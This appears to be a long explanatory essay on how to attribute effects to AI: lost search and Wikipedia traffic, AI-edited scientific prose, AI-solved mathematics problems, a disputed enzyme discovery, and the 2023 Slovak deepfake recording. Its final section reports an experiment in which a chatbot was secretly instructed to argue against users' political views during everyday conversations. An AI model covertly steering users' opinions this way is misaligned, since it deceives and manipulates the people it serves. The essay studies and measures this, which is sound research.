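The loss over all searches is smaller than 38 percent because most searches had no summary. Based on the averages above, 100 searches led to about 52 outside clicks with summaries available and would have led to about 62 without them, a loss of roughly 16 percent. People did not search more often when they had summaries, so extra searches did not make up the difference.

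The experiment is limited too, because its participants were all paid volunteers from a survey website using Chrome on a desktop computer. Hiding the summaries, like blocking ChatGPT in Italy, also doesn't restore earlier conditions, since some people had by then taken their factual questions to chatbots. The experiment is still by far the strongest evidence available on how a summary affects the clicks on a search.

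### Counting people when bots read too

Wikipedia's own totals should show the same loss, but human readers have become hard to count. In the spring of 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, noticed unusually high traffic that looked human, much of it apparently from Brazil. It improved its bot detection, applied the new rules to its records from March to August, and found that much of the surge had come from bots built to avoid detection. With the bots removed, human page views were roughly 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024.

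The Pew Research Center (2026) counted more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by known bots in 2025. Over the past decade, human readers have viewed about 508 million Wikipedia pages a day, or 185 billion a year. If the filters missed one more bot view for every ten they caught, the human total would be nearly 5 percent too high, an error as large as the effect that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute to AI Overviews. Pew also excluded any page that got less than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of its views from mobile phones, since human traffic is rarely so uniform. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan partly avoid the problem by counting only human visits that arrive from a search engine, which leaves out crawlers that go straight to a page.

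The 8 percent figure compares 2024 with 2025 without a comparison group, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed between those years. A writer for The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, calls AI summaries "the convenient explanation" and thinks a generational change in habits is the deeper one. The article cites figures from the traffic firm Similarweb showing that Wikipedia lost 23 percent of its monthly visits between 2022 and 2025. That period began well before Google's summaries, which is a reason not to attribute the entire fall to Google. It also includes the arrival of ChatGPT, so AI may still have contributed in other ways.

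The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) says in its draft plan for 2026–27 that page views and visits from Google are falling while bot traffic is rising at an unprecedented rate, and calls this a structural shift. The foundation pays to serve pages to bots as well as to people.

### News publishers

For newspapers, the list of other possible causes is longer. Google regularly changes how it ranks pages, and its August 2024 update came three months after it launched AI Overviews in the United States. Facebook cut back the news it showed its users, and its parent company blocked news in Canada from August 2023. News traffic also rises and falls with events. Even without AI, a newspaper should expect less traffic in 2025 than in 2024, when there was an American presidential election.

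Splitting visits by source helps with some of this. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, did so for 30 newspaper websites. Before May 2024, visits from search engines held steady while direct visits declined moderately. From May 2024, both declined. The timing fits Google's summaries and, nearly as well, the August ranking update, so Zhao and Berman restrict their main analysis to the earlier period. The early decline in direct visits began around the start of 2023, soon after both ChatGPT's release and the American midterm elections, after which interest in the news normally drops.

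The experiment by Agarwal and Sen avoids the ranking problem, because everyone in it used the same search engine in the same weeks and the extension did not change the order of the links. But it covers all kinds of websites together. Advertising data from the firm Index Exchange, as summarised by PPC Land, suggest that the steepest falls were at health and education sites rather than news sites. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, since a summary can explain a symptom more easily than it can replace a report of that morning's events. Companies' own explanations combine AI with other causes. When Bauer Media Group announced in April 2026 that it would close its German digital subsidiary, cutting 160 jobs, it named lost clicks from AI Overviews as one of three pressures.

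Publishers can also refuse to let AI companies copy their articles by listing the companies' crawlers in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors what they may read. About three quarters of the leading newspapers did this at some point, mostly in the second half of 2023. Zhao and Berman compared newspapers that had just blocked the crawlers with others that had not yet blocked them or never did. Within six weeks of blocking, newspapers' traffic was about 7 percent lower than expected from the comparison group.

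Part of that fall could be lost bot traffic, so Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis with records from a panel of American households. They found about the same decline among human readers, although the interval runs from a loss of about 14 percent to a gain of 2 percent. They found no sign that traffic to the sites that blocked the bots had been falling beforehand. When they assigned made-up blocking dates at random, the declines disappeared.

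Even so, a 7 percent fall in visits is large for the mechanism that Zhao and Berman propose. They note that chatbots sent publishers few readers before May 2024, and suggest instead that people who saw a newspaper's name less often in chatbots' answers became less likely to visit it directly. For this to reduce a large newspaper's visits so much within six weeks in 2023, a great many of its readers would have had to rely on chatbots to remind them of it. A change that publishers made at about the same time, such as a new paywall or a cut in marketing, could have caused a similar fall. Zhao and Berman checked for other changes in the robots.txt file and found none at 19 of the 24 newspapers that blocked AI crawlers, but adding a paywall might not change that file.

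The estimate stops being statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Smaller publishers, ranked from 101st to 500th by traffic, saw no decline. The estimate measures what a newspaper loses by blocking AI companies while its competitors let them in, not AI's overall effect on newspapers. A publisher could lose readers by blocking and still be worse off than if chatbots did not exist.

Google disputes that its AI summaries harm publishers. It argues that they make searching easier, lead people to search more and link to useful pages, and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality because readers arrive more interested. In August 2025 it said that total clicks from its search engine to websites had stayed roughly stable over the previous year. A stable total would not settle the matter, because there might have been more clicks without the summaries, and growth in searches could hide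 a fall in clicks per search.

Agarwal and Sen could test two of these claims. People who saw summaries did not search more than people who didn't, and they did not stay longer on the websites they reached, which is a usual sign of interest. Links inside the summaries supplied about 8 percent of all clicks. Google could test the claims on billions of searches instead of 70,000, but so far it has published its conclusions without the data.

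### What people read

Many of these studies count visits partly because visits are easy to count. But a reader may be no worse off for skipping a visit. Someone who gets the boiling point of ethanol from a summary saves a few seconds, provided the summary is right. In Agarwal and Sen's closing survey, though, people who had gone without summaries rated their searches as highly as people who had them. That is hard to reconcile with a large benefit, unless the time saved was too short to remember two weeks later.

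Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used votes to test whether Stack Overflow had lost only its worst questions. The share of badly rated questions did not change after ChatGPT, so the site lost good and bad questions alike. Burtch and colleagues found that the remaining questions contained more long words, which they take as a sign of greater complexity. Votes come from the people who stayed, and long words are a crude measure of difficulty. Neither measure shows whether programmers got better or worse answers from ChatGPT than they would have from each other. When programmers ask in a private chat, the next person with the same problem also can't find the answer, as they could on Stack Overflow.

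AI does not necessarily reduce the variety of what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a trial that The Washington Post ran on its website in October and early November 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search box, 10,922 got an AI-written answer above the usual results, with links to up to five of the newspaper's articles. The rest got only the usual results. The paper concluded that AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse and also increased how much information they had in common.

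The randomization was slightly imperfect because the newspaper changed the proportion of readers who got the AI answer from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for those differences hardly changed the estimates. A greater limitation is that every article in the trial came from one newspaper. Readers who followed the AI answer to a different story were still reading The Washington Post, whereas the summaries at the top of a Google page affect whether people reach a newspaper at all.

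## Scientific papers and solved problems

Chatbot prose in journals is weak evidence that AI has changed how much research gets done or what the research is about. A scientist who uses a chatbot to polish a paragraph may not write more papers as a result, and one who writes more papers may keep studying the same topics. Researchers have studied AI's effects on prose, output and choice of topics separately, and they know much more about the effects on prose than about the other two. AI's contribution is far easier to identify in mathematics, where it has recently solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

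### Words that chatbots overuse

Many authors do not disclose that they used AI, and software that judges whether AI wrote a particular text is often wrong. But small changes in word choice become detectable across a hundred thousand papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues identified 379 words, among them "delves", "potential" and "these", that became markedly more common in biomedical abstracts in 2024. They excluded words tied to particular subjects, because a new disease would make its own name more common even if nobody used AI.

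They then estimated AI use in much the way that statisticians estimate excess deaths in a pandemic, by projecting what would have happened and subtracting it from what did. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method and applied it to 1.2 million open-access papers. For the word "these", the original calculation goes like this:

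1. Find the share of abstracts that contained "these" in each month from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT.
2. Fit a straight line through those 60 months and extend it to December 2025. The line predicts 33 percent.
3. Count the abstracts that actually contained "these" in December 2025. The figure is 50 percent.
4. Subtract. The excess is 17 percentage points, so AI must have edited at least 17 percent of the abstracts.

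The true share must be higher. AI does not put "these" into every abstract it edits, and about a third of those abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so the editing leaves no trace in them. To allow for this, let β be the share of abstracts that AI has edited, p the projected frequency of the word, q the observed frequency, and r the frequency in AI-edited abstracts. Then

q = (1 − β)p + βr, and so β = (q − p) / (r − p).

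Nobody knows r, but it cannot be more than 1, and β is smallest when r = 1. For "these", that minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25 percent.

Holzwarth and colleagues tighten the bound further by counting every paper that contains any word from a list. With a longer list, nearly every AI-edited paper contains at least one of the words, which brings r close to 1. But nearly every human-written paper then contains one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. They therefore tried 19 list lengths and kept the one that gave the highest bound without too large a standard error.

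By this method, 68 percent of biomedical abstracts and 89 percent of full papers had traces of AI by December 2025. The 89 percent includes papers in which AI only corrected a few sentences. Among random 255-word passages, 68 percent of those from Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, had traces of AI, compared with 32 percent of those from Methods sections.

### When the projection goes wrong

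These estimates have no comparison group. They depend entirely on a projection of how people would have written in 2025 without AI, and that projection gets less reliable every year. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, which would make the estimates too high. Others avoid words known as signs of AI, which would make the estimates too low. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which tendency is stronger, though they expect both to be small compared with the effect of direct editing.

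In a test on simulated papers, the procedure recovered the true share to within two points. But the simulation treated the frequency of each word in human writing as known, so it did not test the projection.

An error in the projection matters more where the marker words were already common. In papers from mainly English-speaking countries, 92 percent contained at least one marker word in 2022 and 96 percent did in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues put AI use there at 37 percent, which implies a projection that about 94 percent would have contained one without AI. If the share without AI would have been 95 percent, the formula gives 0.01 / 0.05, or 20 percent. If it had stayed at 92 percent, the formula gives 0.04 / 0.08, or 50 percent. In the other countries, 79 percent of papers contained a marker word in 2022, and the estimate of 72 percent would move by only two or three points if the projection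 were off by one or two. So AI use is clearly more common in countries where most authors are not native English speakers, but the figure for the English-speaking countries is uncertain.

### Comparing papers with AI's own prose

Weixin Liang and colleagues instead used samples of AI writing to estimate how much of it published papers contain. Their study, a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), covers 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They treated the text of a set of papers as a mixture of human-written and AI-altered sentences, and found the proportion of AI-altered sentences that makes the observed words most probable.

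Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 5 percent of AI sentences and 2 percent of sentences in new papers. The AI share of sentences in the new papers is then (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25 percent. The real calculation uses many words at once in the same way.

The 5 percent in the example has to be measured on a sample of AI-written text. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), which applies the method to research grants, created its sample by having the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 rewrite human abstracts. If applicants had moved to a newer model that used "pivotal" in only 3 percent of its sentences, the true share in the example would be (2 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 50 percent, but the old sample would give 25 percent. The choice of model and instructions also matters in practice. On the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, Liang's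 team estimated a share of 18 percent, while Geng and Trotta estimated 35 percent.

Using AI samples from the current year would help, but authors use many models and give them different instructions. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to estimate the share of AI sentences in each paper. This is even harder than estimating the share for a whole field, because one paper has far fewer sentences to average over.

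Kyle Siler used a third approach, comparing how often marker words occur per thousand words before and after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues think his figure of 57 percent for full papers in 2025 is too low, because the method implicitly assumes that people and AI never use the words at the same rate.

| Researchers | Texts | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Abstracts edited with AI, as a lower bound | 14% |
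| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September | Sentences altered by AI | 23% |
| Siler | Full papers from four publishers | Papers edited with AI | 36% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Abstracts edited with AI | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | Papers with AI editing anywhere | 52% |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different units. If every author let AI rewrite a quarter of their sentences, Liang's method would give 25 percent and Holzwarth's could give nearly 100 percent, and both would be right.

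Surveys are a rough check. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70 percent of respondents used AI to help with writing. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports a different 2025 survey in which 58 percent used AI tools for any part of their work, up from 37 percent in 2024. Writing is only one use of AI, so the second figure should be the higher one, and the two surveys must have reached different kinds of researcher. Even so, every method leaves little doubt that AI editing became common within three years, and hardly anything else could have spread the same few hundred words through papers on every subject.

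### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, ran an AI-text detector on the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. They compared authors whose abstracts began to show signs of AI with similar authors whose abstracts did not, before and after that point. Adopters' output rose by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on their field and background.

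The comparison includes author fixed effects, so it measures each author against their own past, and authors who have always been prolific do not distort it. But fixed effects cannot remove the effect of a change in an author's life that happened at about the same time as adoption. A doctoral student in the final year might post three papers after posting none the year before, and might use a chatbot for the first time because there is suddenly so much to write. The three papers would then be counted as an effect of AI. The studies of Danish and American firms had the same selection problem.

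The detector can also bias the results, because it can only spot AI use when someone posts a paper. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written abstracts. Someone who posts one paper in a year then has a 5 percent chance of being mistakenly recorded as an adopter, while someone who posts ten has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Authors who do use AI occasionally will also tend to get their first flag during a busy period. In both cases, high output leads to recorded adoption instead of the other way round. Leaving the flagged paper out of the count would reduce this bias but not remove it, because papers in a busy period come close together.

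Errors that make the effect look smaller are just as likely. An author who had used AI for a year before the detector flagged it would have some AI-assisted papers in the "before" period, and the comparison group must contain authors whose AI use the detector missed. The second error gets worse as AI spreads. If AI has left traces in two thirds of biomedical abstracts, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate for late 2025, the remaining third is an odd baseline for research without AI.

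Even if AI caused a rise in the number of papers, people may not be doing more research. A scientist who finds it hard to write in English may, with AI's help, finish drafts they would otherwise have abandoned. Others may split the same work into more papers, which takes little effort once a chatbot writes the introductions.

Whether authors split their work in this way depends partly on what universities reward. Issues in Science and Technology describes incentives that favour speed and volume, which make AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. Paper mills, which sell ready-made papers to people who need publications, existed long before ChatGPT but can now produce papers more cheaply. If a rise in output requires both a chatbot and a promotion system that counts papers, it belongs to the attributable share of each, and a university could prevent it by changing how it promotes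 people.

More papers also don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Complex writing used to be associated with better papers, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI had reversed this, leading to an influx of manuscripts with complex writing and underwhelming content.

### Do they study different things?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature*, is the best-known work on what scientists choose to study. The team examined 41.3 million natural science papers and identified those that used AI as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies images of cells. Most of that research is older than chatbots. According to the University of Chicago, where one team member works, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations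 and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But where AI is used, the range of topics is 4.63 percent smaller and scientists engage with each other's work 22 percent less.

The factor of three comes from comparing different people, and scientists who take up AI are likely to have bigger teams, more money and more data. Kusumegi's team, which followed the same authors over time, found factors of 1.24 to 1.89. The two studies concern different kinds of AI, so the gap between their figures isn't an exact measure of selection, but selection probably explains much of it.

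The narrowing is a relative effect too. Hao's team compared the spread of topics among AI papers with the spread among other papers, and a narrower set of AI papers need not make science as a whole narrower. Suppose a field publishes 90 papers a year on 30 topics, and then ten AI papers are added on the five topics with the most data. The AI papers cover fewer topics than the others, but the field still covers 30. It narrows only if the AI papers replace papers on the other 25 topics, either because the researchers would otherwise have worked on those topics or because funders moved money away from them.

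Even so, AI could plausibly narrow research, because it works best where data are plentiful and so draws people to well-studied questions. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a case where AI had the opposite effect because it supplied the missing data. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which scientists previously had to work out by slow experiments. After its release, basic research on proteins that had no known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins that already had one.

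Hill and Stein's design is stronger for estimating a cause. It avoids self-selection because it compares proteins with and without a structure in AlphaFold's database, and a cut in research budgets or a change in how universities count papers should affect work on both groups. It still relies on parallel trends. Some of the measured gap may also come from scientists who moved from well-known proteins to obscure ones. Each move counts twice, as in the American payroll records, which exaggerates the size of the effect, but the move is still a real change in the direction of research. Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early drug development had followed. The number of structures that scientists determine by experiment has also hardly changed.

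The evidence of narrowing is weaker for chatbots. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tests whether, after 2022, topic diversity fell or the connections between papers changed, using about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines from mathematics to health. It reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The adopters in Kusumegi's study cited a more diverse literature than other authors, with more books and more recent, less-cited work, but a chatbot that suggests references could produce that result without anyone changing what they study. It may also be too early to see an effect. A research project often takes years from grant to publication, so many papers that appeared in 2025 describe work that people planned before they had a capable chatbot.

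### Open problems in mathematics

The change in mathematics in 2026 is visible without a detector or a matched group of authors. In a LessWrong post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

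The long record makes it easy to estimate what would have happened without AI. Before 2026, mathematicians resolved fewer than one of these problems a year on average. Suppose that without AI they would have matched their record pace of four a year. They would then have resolved two problems in those six months instead of 32, so the share attributable to AI would be 30 / 32, or 94 percent. Using the average rate instead raises the share to about 99 percent. This projection could be several times too low without changing the conclusion, whereas an error of one or two points in the projection for English-speaking countries above could halve that estimate. A rival cause would need to have made mathematicians more than ten times as productive within a few months, and no one has suggested one.

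Solved problems can help measure AI's effect on research only if the record shows accurately when each was solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of these changed from "open" to "solved", about five or six a month. But mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, and the status changed only when somebody rediscovered or checked the old proof. The site was also gaining readers, so more people were looking at the problems. A researcher who took the date of each status change as the date of the solution would misjudge the rate of progress both before and after AI. Famous problems are more reliable for this purpose, because a proof of one would not go unnoticed for years.

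A proof is also easier to check than the value of a scientific paper. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. According to Fortune (2026), the result was announced on a Sunday afternoon, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can check each step automatically.

Checking a proof can show that it is right, but showing who did the work takes a record of how it was produced, and that record is less complete. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on one day in October. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it obtained a result on roughly 9 percent of them. The results fully solve 63 percent of the 372 problems and prove special cases of another 27 percent. Complete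 Lean proofs accompany 42 percent, and OpenAI withdrew three of the results within days. It published the prompts (the instructions people gave the model) for only ten. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) adds that the model is an unreleased internal one, so nobody outside the company can test it on the same problems.

For 362 of the 372 results, the public cannot tell whether the prompt contained only the problem or also sketched an approach that an expert had spent a month on. The scale of the release makes such detailed help unlikely. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The problems also come from most areas of mathematics, and few companies could find experts to supply the main idea for hundreds of them.

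The baseline addresses whether the proofs would exist without AI. The missing prompts bear on a narrower question, whether AI could have found the proofs without help. djbinder counts problems solved "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, proved the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, working with the company's internal models. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859, so Alpöge would almost certainly not have proved it without AI. The models might not have proved it that month without him either. If so, 100 percent of the result is attributable to each, and a log of the work could not show how to divide the credit between them.

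### The enzyme that two groups found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its AI agents had found an unusual enzyme system in DNA databases. The system has repeats similar to those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as a strange repeating pattern in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, according to the company, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In early October the system's function was still unknown.

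Within days, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre questioned the claim. He had worked on the subject as a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, where his team had been sharing its unpublished research with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

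Three explanations fit what outsiders know. Claude may have found the system in the databases by itself. Anthropic's scientists may have used their own expertise to point the agents towards the right kind of repeat. Or something from the Copenhagen conversations may have reached the model or the team without Anthropic knowing. The first two would look identical in the finished result, and only a full, dated record of the instructions could tell them apart. The third is harder to rule out from outside, because that would require inspecting the training data and checking who had access to what.

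The enzyme discovery lacks the features that make mathematical results easy to judge. When someone publishes a proof of a known open problem, everyone knows that nobody had published one before. Nobody keeps a list of undiscovered enzymes, and other researchers can't see what a team has found but not yet published. There is also no record of how many such systems biologists find in a normal year, which could show whether 21 hours of searching achieved anything unusual. Confirming what the enzyme does takes laboratory work, because no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof.

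Even a complete log would not change the fact that, if Mestre is right, the Copenhagen team already had the finding and would presumably have published it. Biologists would then have learned of the system without Anthropic's agents, perhaps a few months later, so the agents' attributable share of the discovery would be close to zero even if they had made it with no human help. Claude might still deserve some credit for the Copenhagen result, since the team had been using it, but judging how much it contributed would require the team's conversations with it.

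## AI and election results: Slovakia in 2023 and the chatbot experiments

A sudden run of solutions to famous mathematics problems stands out because decades of earlier attempts failed. A surprising election result is harder to attribute to AI, because each election happens only once and such results were common long before AI. Commentators have still blamed AI for some of them, and the best-known case is Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023.

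Two days before the vote, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia (PS), seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. PS then lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, a former prime minister who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. According to the subheading of The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), "a digitally altered video swung a recent national election".

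De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, describe the reasoning behind such reports. Šimečka had led in the polls, and he lost after the recording came out during the two-day "silence period" before the vote, when Slovak media may not discuss the election. This reasoning lacks the counterfactual, which is how Slovaks would have voted if nobody had released the recording.

### How many voters the recording would have had to move

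*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces how the recording spread on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court, posted it on his Telegram channel, where about 13,000 people viewed it. Around 15:00 a former member of parliament, Peter Marček, posted it on Facebook. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP published a correction shortly before 22:00, and Facebook labelled the recording as false the same day. The fact-checker counted more than 100,000 views, plus 30,000 for one Instagram post. With Telegram, that makes about 143,000 recorded views.

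The official record, *Zápisnica Štátnej komisie pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán* (Štátna komisia pre voľby, 2023), lists 681,017 votes for Smer and 533,136 for PS out of 2,967,896 valid votes, a lead of 147,881 votes, or about 5 percentage points. Each voter who switches from PS to Smer changes the gap by two votes, so about 74,000 switchers would account for the lead.

| What the recording would have had to do | Voters needed | Share of recorded views |
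|---|---|---|
| Turn PS voters into Smer voters | 73,941 | 52% |
| Keep PS voters at home, or send them to other parties | 147,881 | 103% |
| Bring out Smer voters who would have stayed at home | 147,881 | 103% |

Even if every view came from a different voter, the recording would have had to switch more than half of them from PS to Smer to change the result. Followers of Harabin or Marček, both pro-Kremlin, were also unlikely to be PS voters.

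The view count is too low because it leaves out private messages, chain emails, TikTok and YouTube. De Nadal and Jančárik warn against treating low public counts as proof of low reach, since propaganda has been moving to messaging apps that outsiders cannot monitor. But even if the recording changed the vote of one listener in twenty, a very large effect for a single clip, it would have needed about 1.5 million listeners to decide the election. That is half of everyone who voted and ten times the recorded views.

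But the vote also determined which parties could form a majority. Fico governed with Hlas and the Slovak National Party (SNS), and the three parties together had 79 of the 150 seats. The SNS won 5.62 percent of the vote, and parties below 5 percent get no seats. If 18,600 of its voters, or one for every eight recorded views, had chosen other parties, the SNS would have dropped out of parliament, and Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 seats between them, short of a majority.

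So the recording almost certainly did not put Smer in first place, but we cannot rule out from the arithmetic that it affected who governed. To do so, it would have had to send its listeners to the SNS, a small party that the faked conversation gave them no obvious reason to choose. Anything else that gained the SNS 0.63 points, such as a good television debate, would have been just as decisive.

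### The polls before and after

The claim that Šimečka had been ahead is true only of some polls. Seven firms published a final poll before the silence period, and all finished interviewing before the recording appeared. Smer led in five of these polls. On average, the seven polls put Smer at 20.4 percent and PS at 17.8. In the election, PS received 18.0 percent, almost the same as its polling average, and Smer received 22.9.

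If the recording had turned voters against Šimečka, PS should have finished below its polls, but it did not. Smer's extra 2.6 points, about 77,000 votes, still need explaining. Polling error could easily account for all of them, since the seven polls had put Smer anywhere between 17.7 and 24.4 percent.

Much of the surprise came on election night, when two exit polls predicted a PS win before the count gave the election to Smer, as The Slovak Spectator reported. But exit pollsters question people who have just voted, in this case two days after the recording came out, so the exit polls would have reflected any effect it had on their votes. The gap between the exit polls and the count must come from something else, such as who agreed to answer. De Nadal and Jančárik note that Fico's supporters tended to distrust pollsters and refuse to cooperate.

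*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording brought disenchanted voters out for Fico. That would fit Smer's late gain in the polls, since it would raise support for Smer without lowering support for PS, but the paper calls its own analysis speculative for lack of data. By the arithmetic above, mobilisation alone could have produced a small part of Smer's lead, but producing all of it would have required more voters than there were recorded views.

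### What else was happening

Fico had many other advantages. The previous coalition had collapsed in December 2022, and Slovakia had been under a caretaker government since. The NDI report *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* (2023) called Smer's victory "not entirely unexpected". De Nadal and Jančárik add that only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, that the war had strained energy supplies, and that 69 percent believed Ukrainian refugees were getting preferential treatment. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in the country since at least 2010.

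Many voters also already feared the kind of election fraud the recording suggested. The share was up to 54 percent in a survey that Kőváry Sólymos cites, and Smer had campaigned on the subject. On the morning the recording appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of rigging the election for PS. Even a precise daily poll could not have separated the effects of the recording and the accusation, because they appeared within half an hour of each other and carried the same message.

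Even if the recording had an effect, AI may not be responsible for all of it. Someone without AI could have hired an impersonator, forged a transcript or put a false caption on a real video. Marček had done something like the last of these earlier in the campaign, when he posted a video of Italian soldiers in Bratislava and suggested they were American. Only the effect beyond what a fake made without AI would have had can be attributed to AI.

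### Romania annulled a vote without measuring an effect

Romania is the other country people often cite. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist with little support in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the vote, two days after the president released intelligence documents about a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu.

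The judges cited undeclared campaign money and the use of digital technologies and AI without the transparency that electoral law requires. They relied on their constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure, which meant deciding whether the campaign had broken the rules and given one candidate an unfair advantage. They did not have to estimate how many votes Georgescu would have received otherwise, just as a sports tribunal can disqualify a runner for doping without estimating how fast the runner would have been without it.

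The ruling is weak evidence about AI's effect on voters, because the court could have reached the same decision whether Georgescu owed his lead to the TikTok campaign, to anger at the established parties or to both.

### Reach times effect

Slovakia cannot rerun its election, but researchers can put limits on what AI could do in one. The limit comes from a simple formula:

shift in vote share = share of voters reached × average effect on those reached − what opponents offset.

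If a party's chatbots talk to 10 percent of voters and win over 4 in every 100 of them, the party gains 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 points. If its rival reaches 5 percent of voters with equally good chatbots, the rival wins back 0.2 points, leaving a net shift of 0.2 points. The gap between the two parties changes by twice the net shift if all the votes move between them.

The Slovak calculation used the same formula to solve for the effect on each person reached. The lead required a shift of 2.5 points, and the recorded views amount to at most 4.8 percent of voters, so the effect would have to be at least 2.5 / 0.048, or 52 points.

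The net shift can be zero even if AI persuades many people, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Multiplying averages in the formula gives the right answer only if the people AI reaches are as easy to persuade as everyone else. If they follow politics closely and made up their minds long ago, the true shift is smaller than the formula's estimate.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers have measured the effect of a persuasive chatbot many times, but nearly always by paying people to talk to one about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured reach and effect together. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they assigned 3,160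 people at random to three groups:

- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
- Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary chatbot, but in the closing survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

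The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money. At the end they asked, among other things, whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 percent interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

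The 1-point difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 3.8 points or more (2.8 standard errors of 1.36 points). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open effect was 0.36, roughly ten times as large.

Low reach explains part of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard anything about basic income from the chatbot. The researchers then put an economic news story and suggested conversation topics on everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60 percent by the end of the experiment. Still, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

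But the effect was also small among people who heard the argument. Velez and colleagues estimated it by dividing the overall covert effect by 51 percent, the share of people the instruction had exposed to its argument, which is the same correction one would apply to Italians who got round the ChatGPT ban. The correction doubles the effect to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the argument heard it 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. This may be because a typical covert conversation had 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

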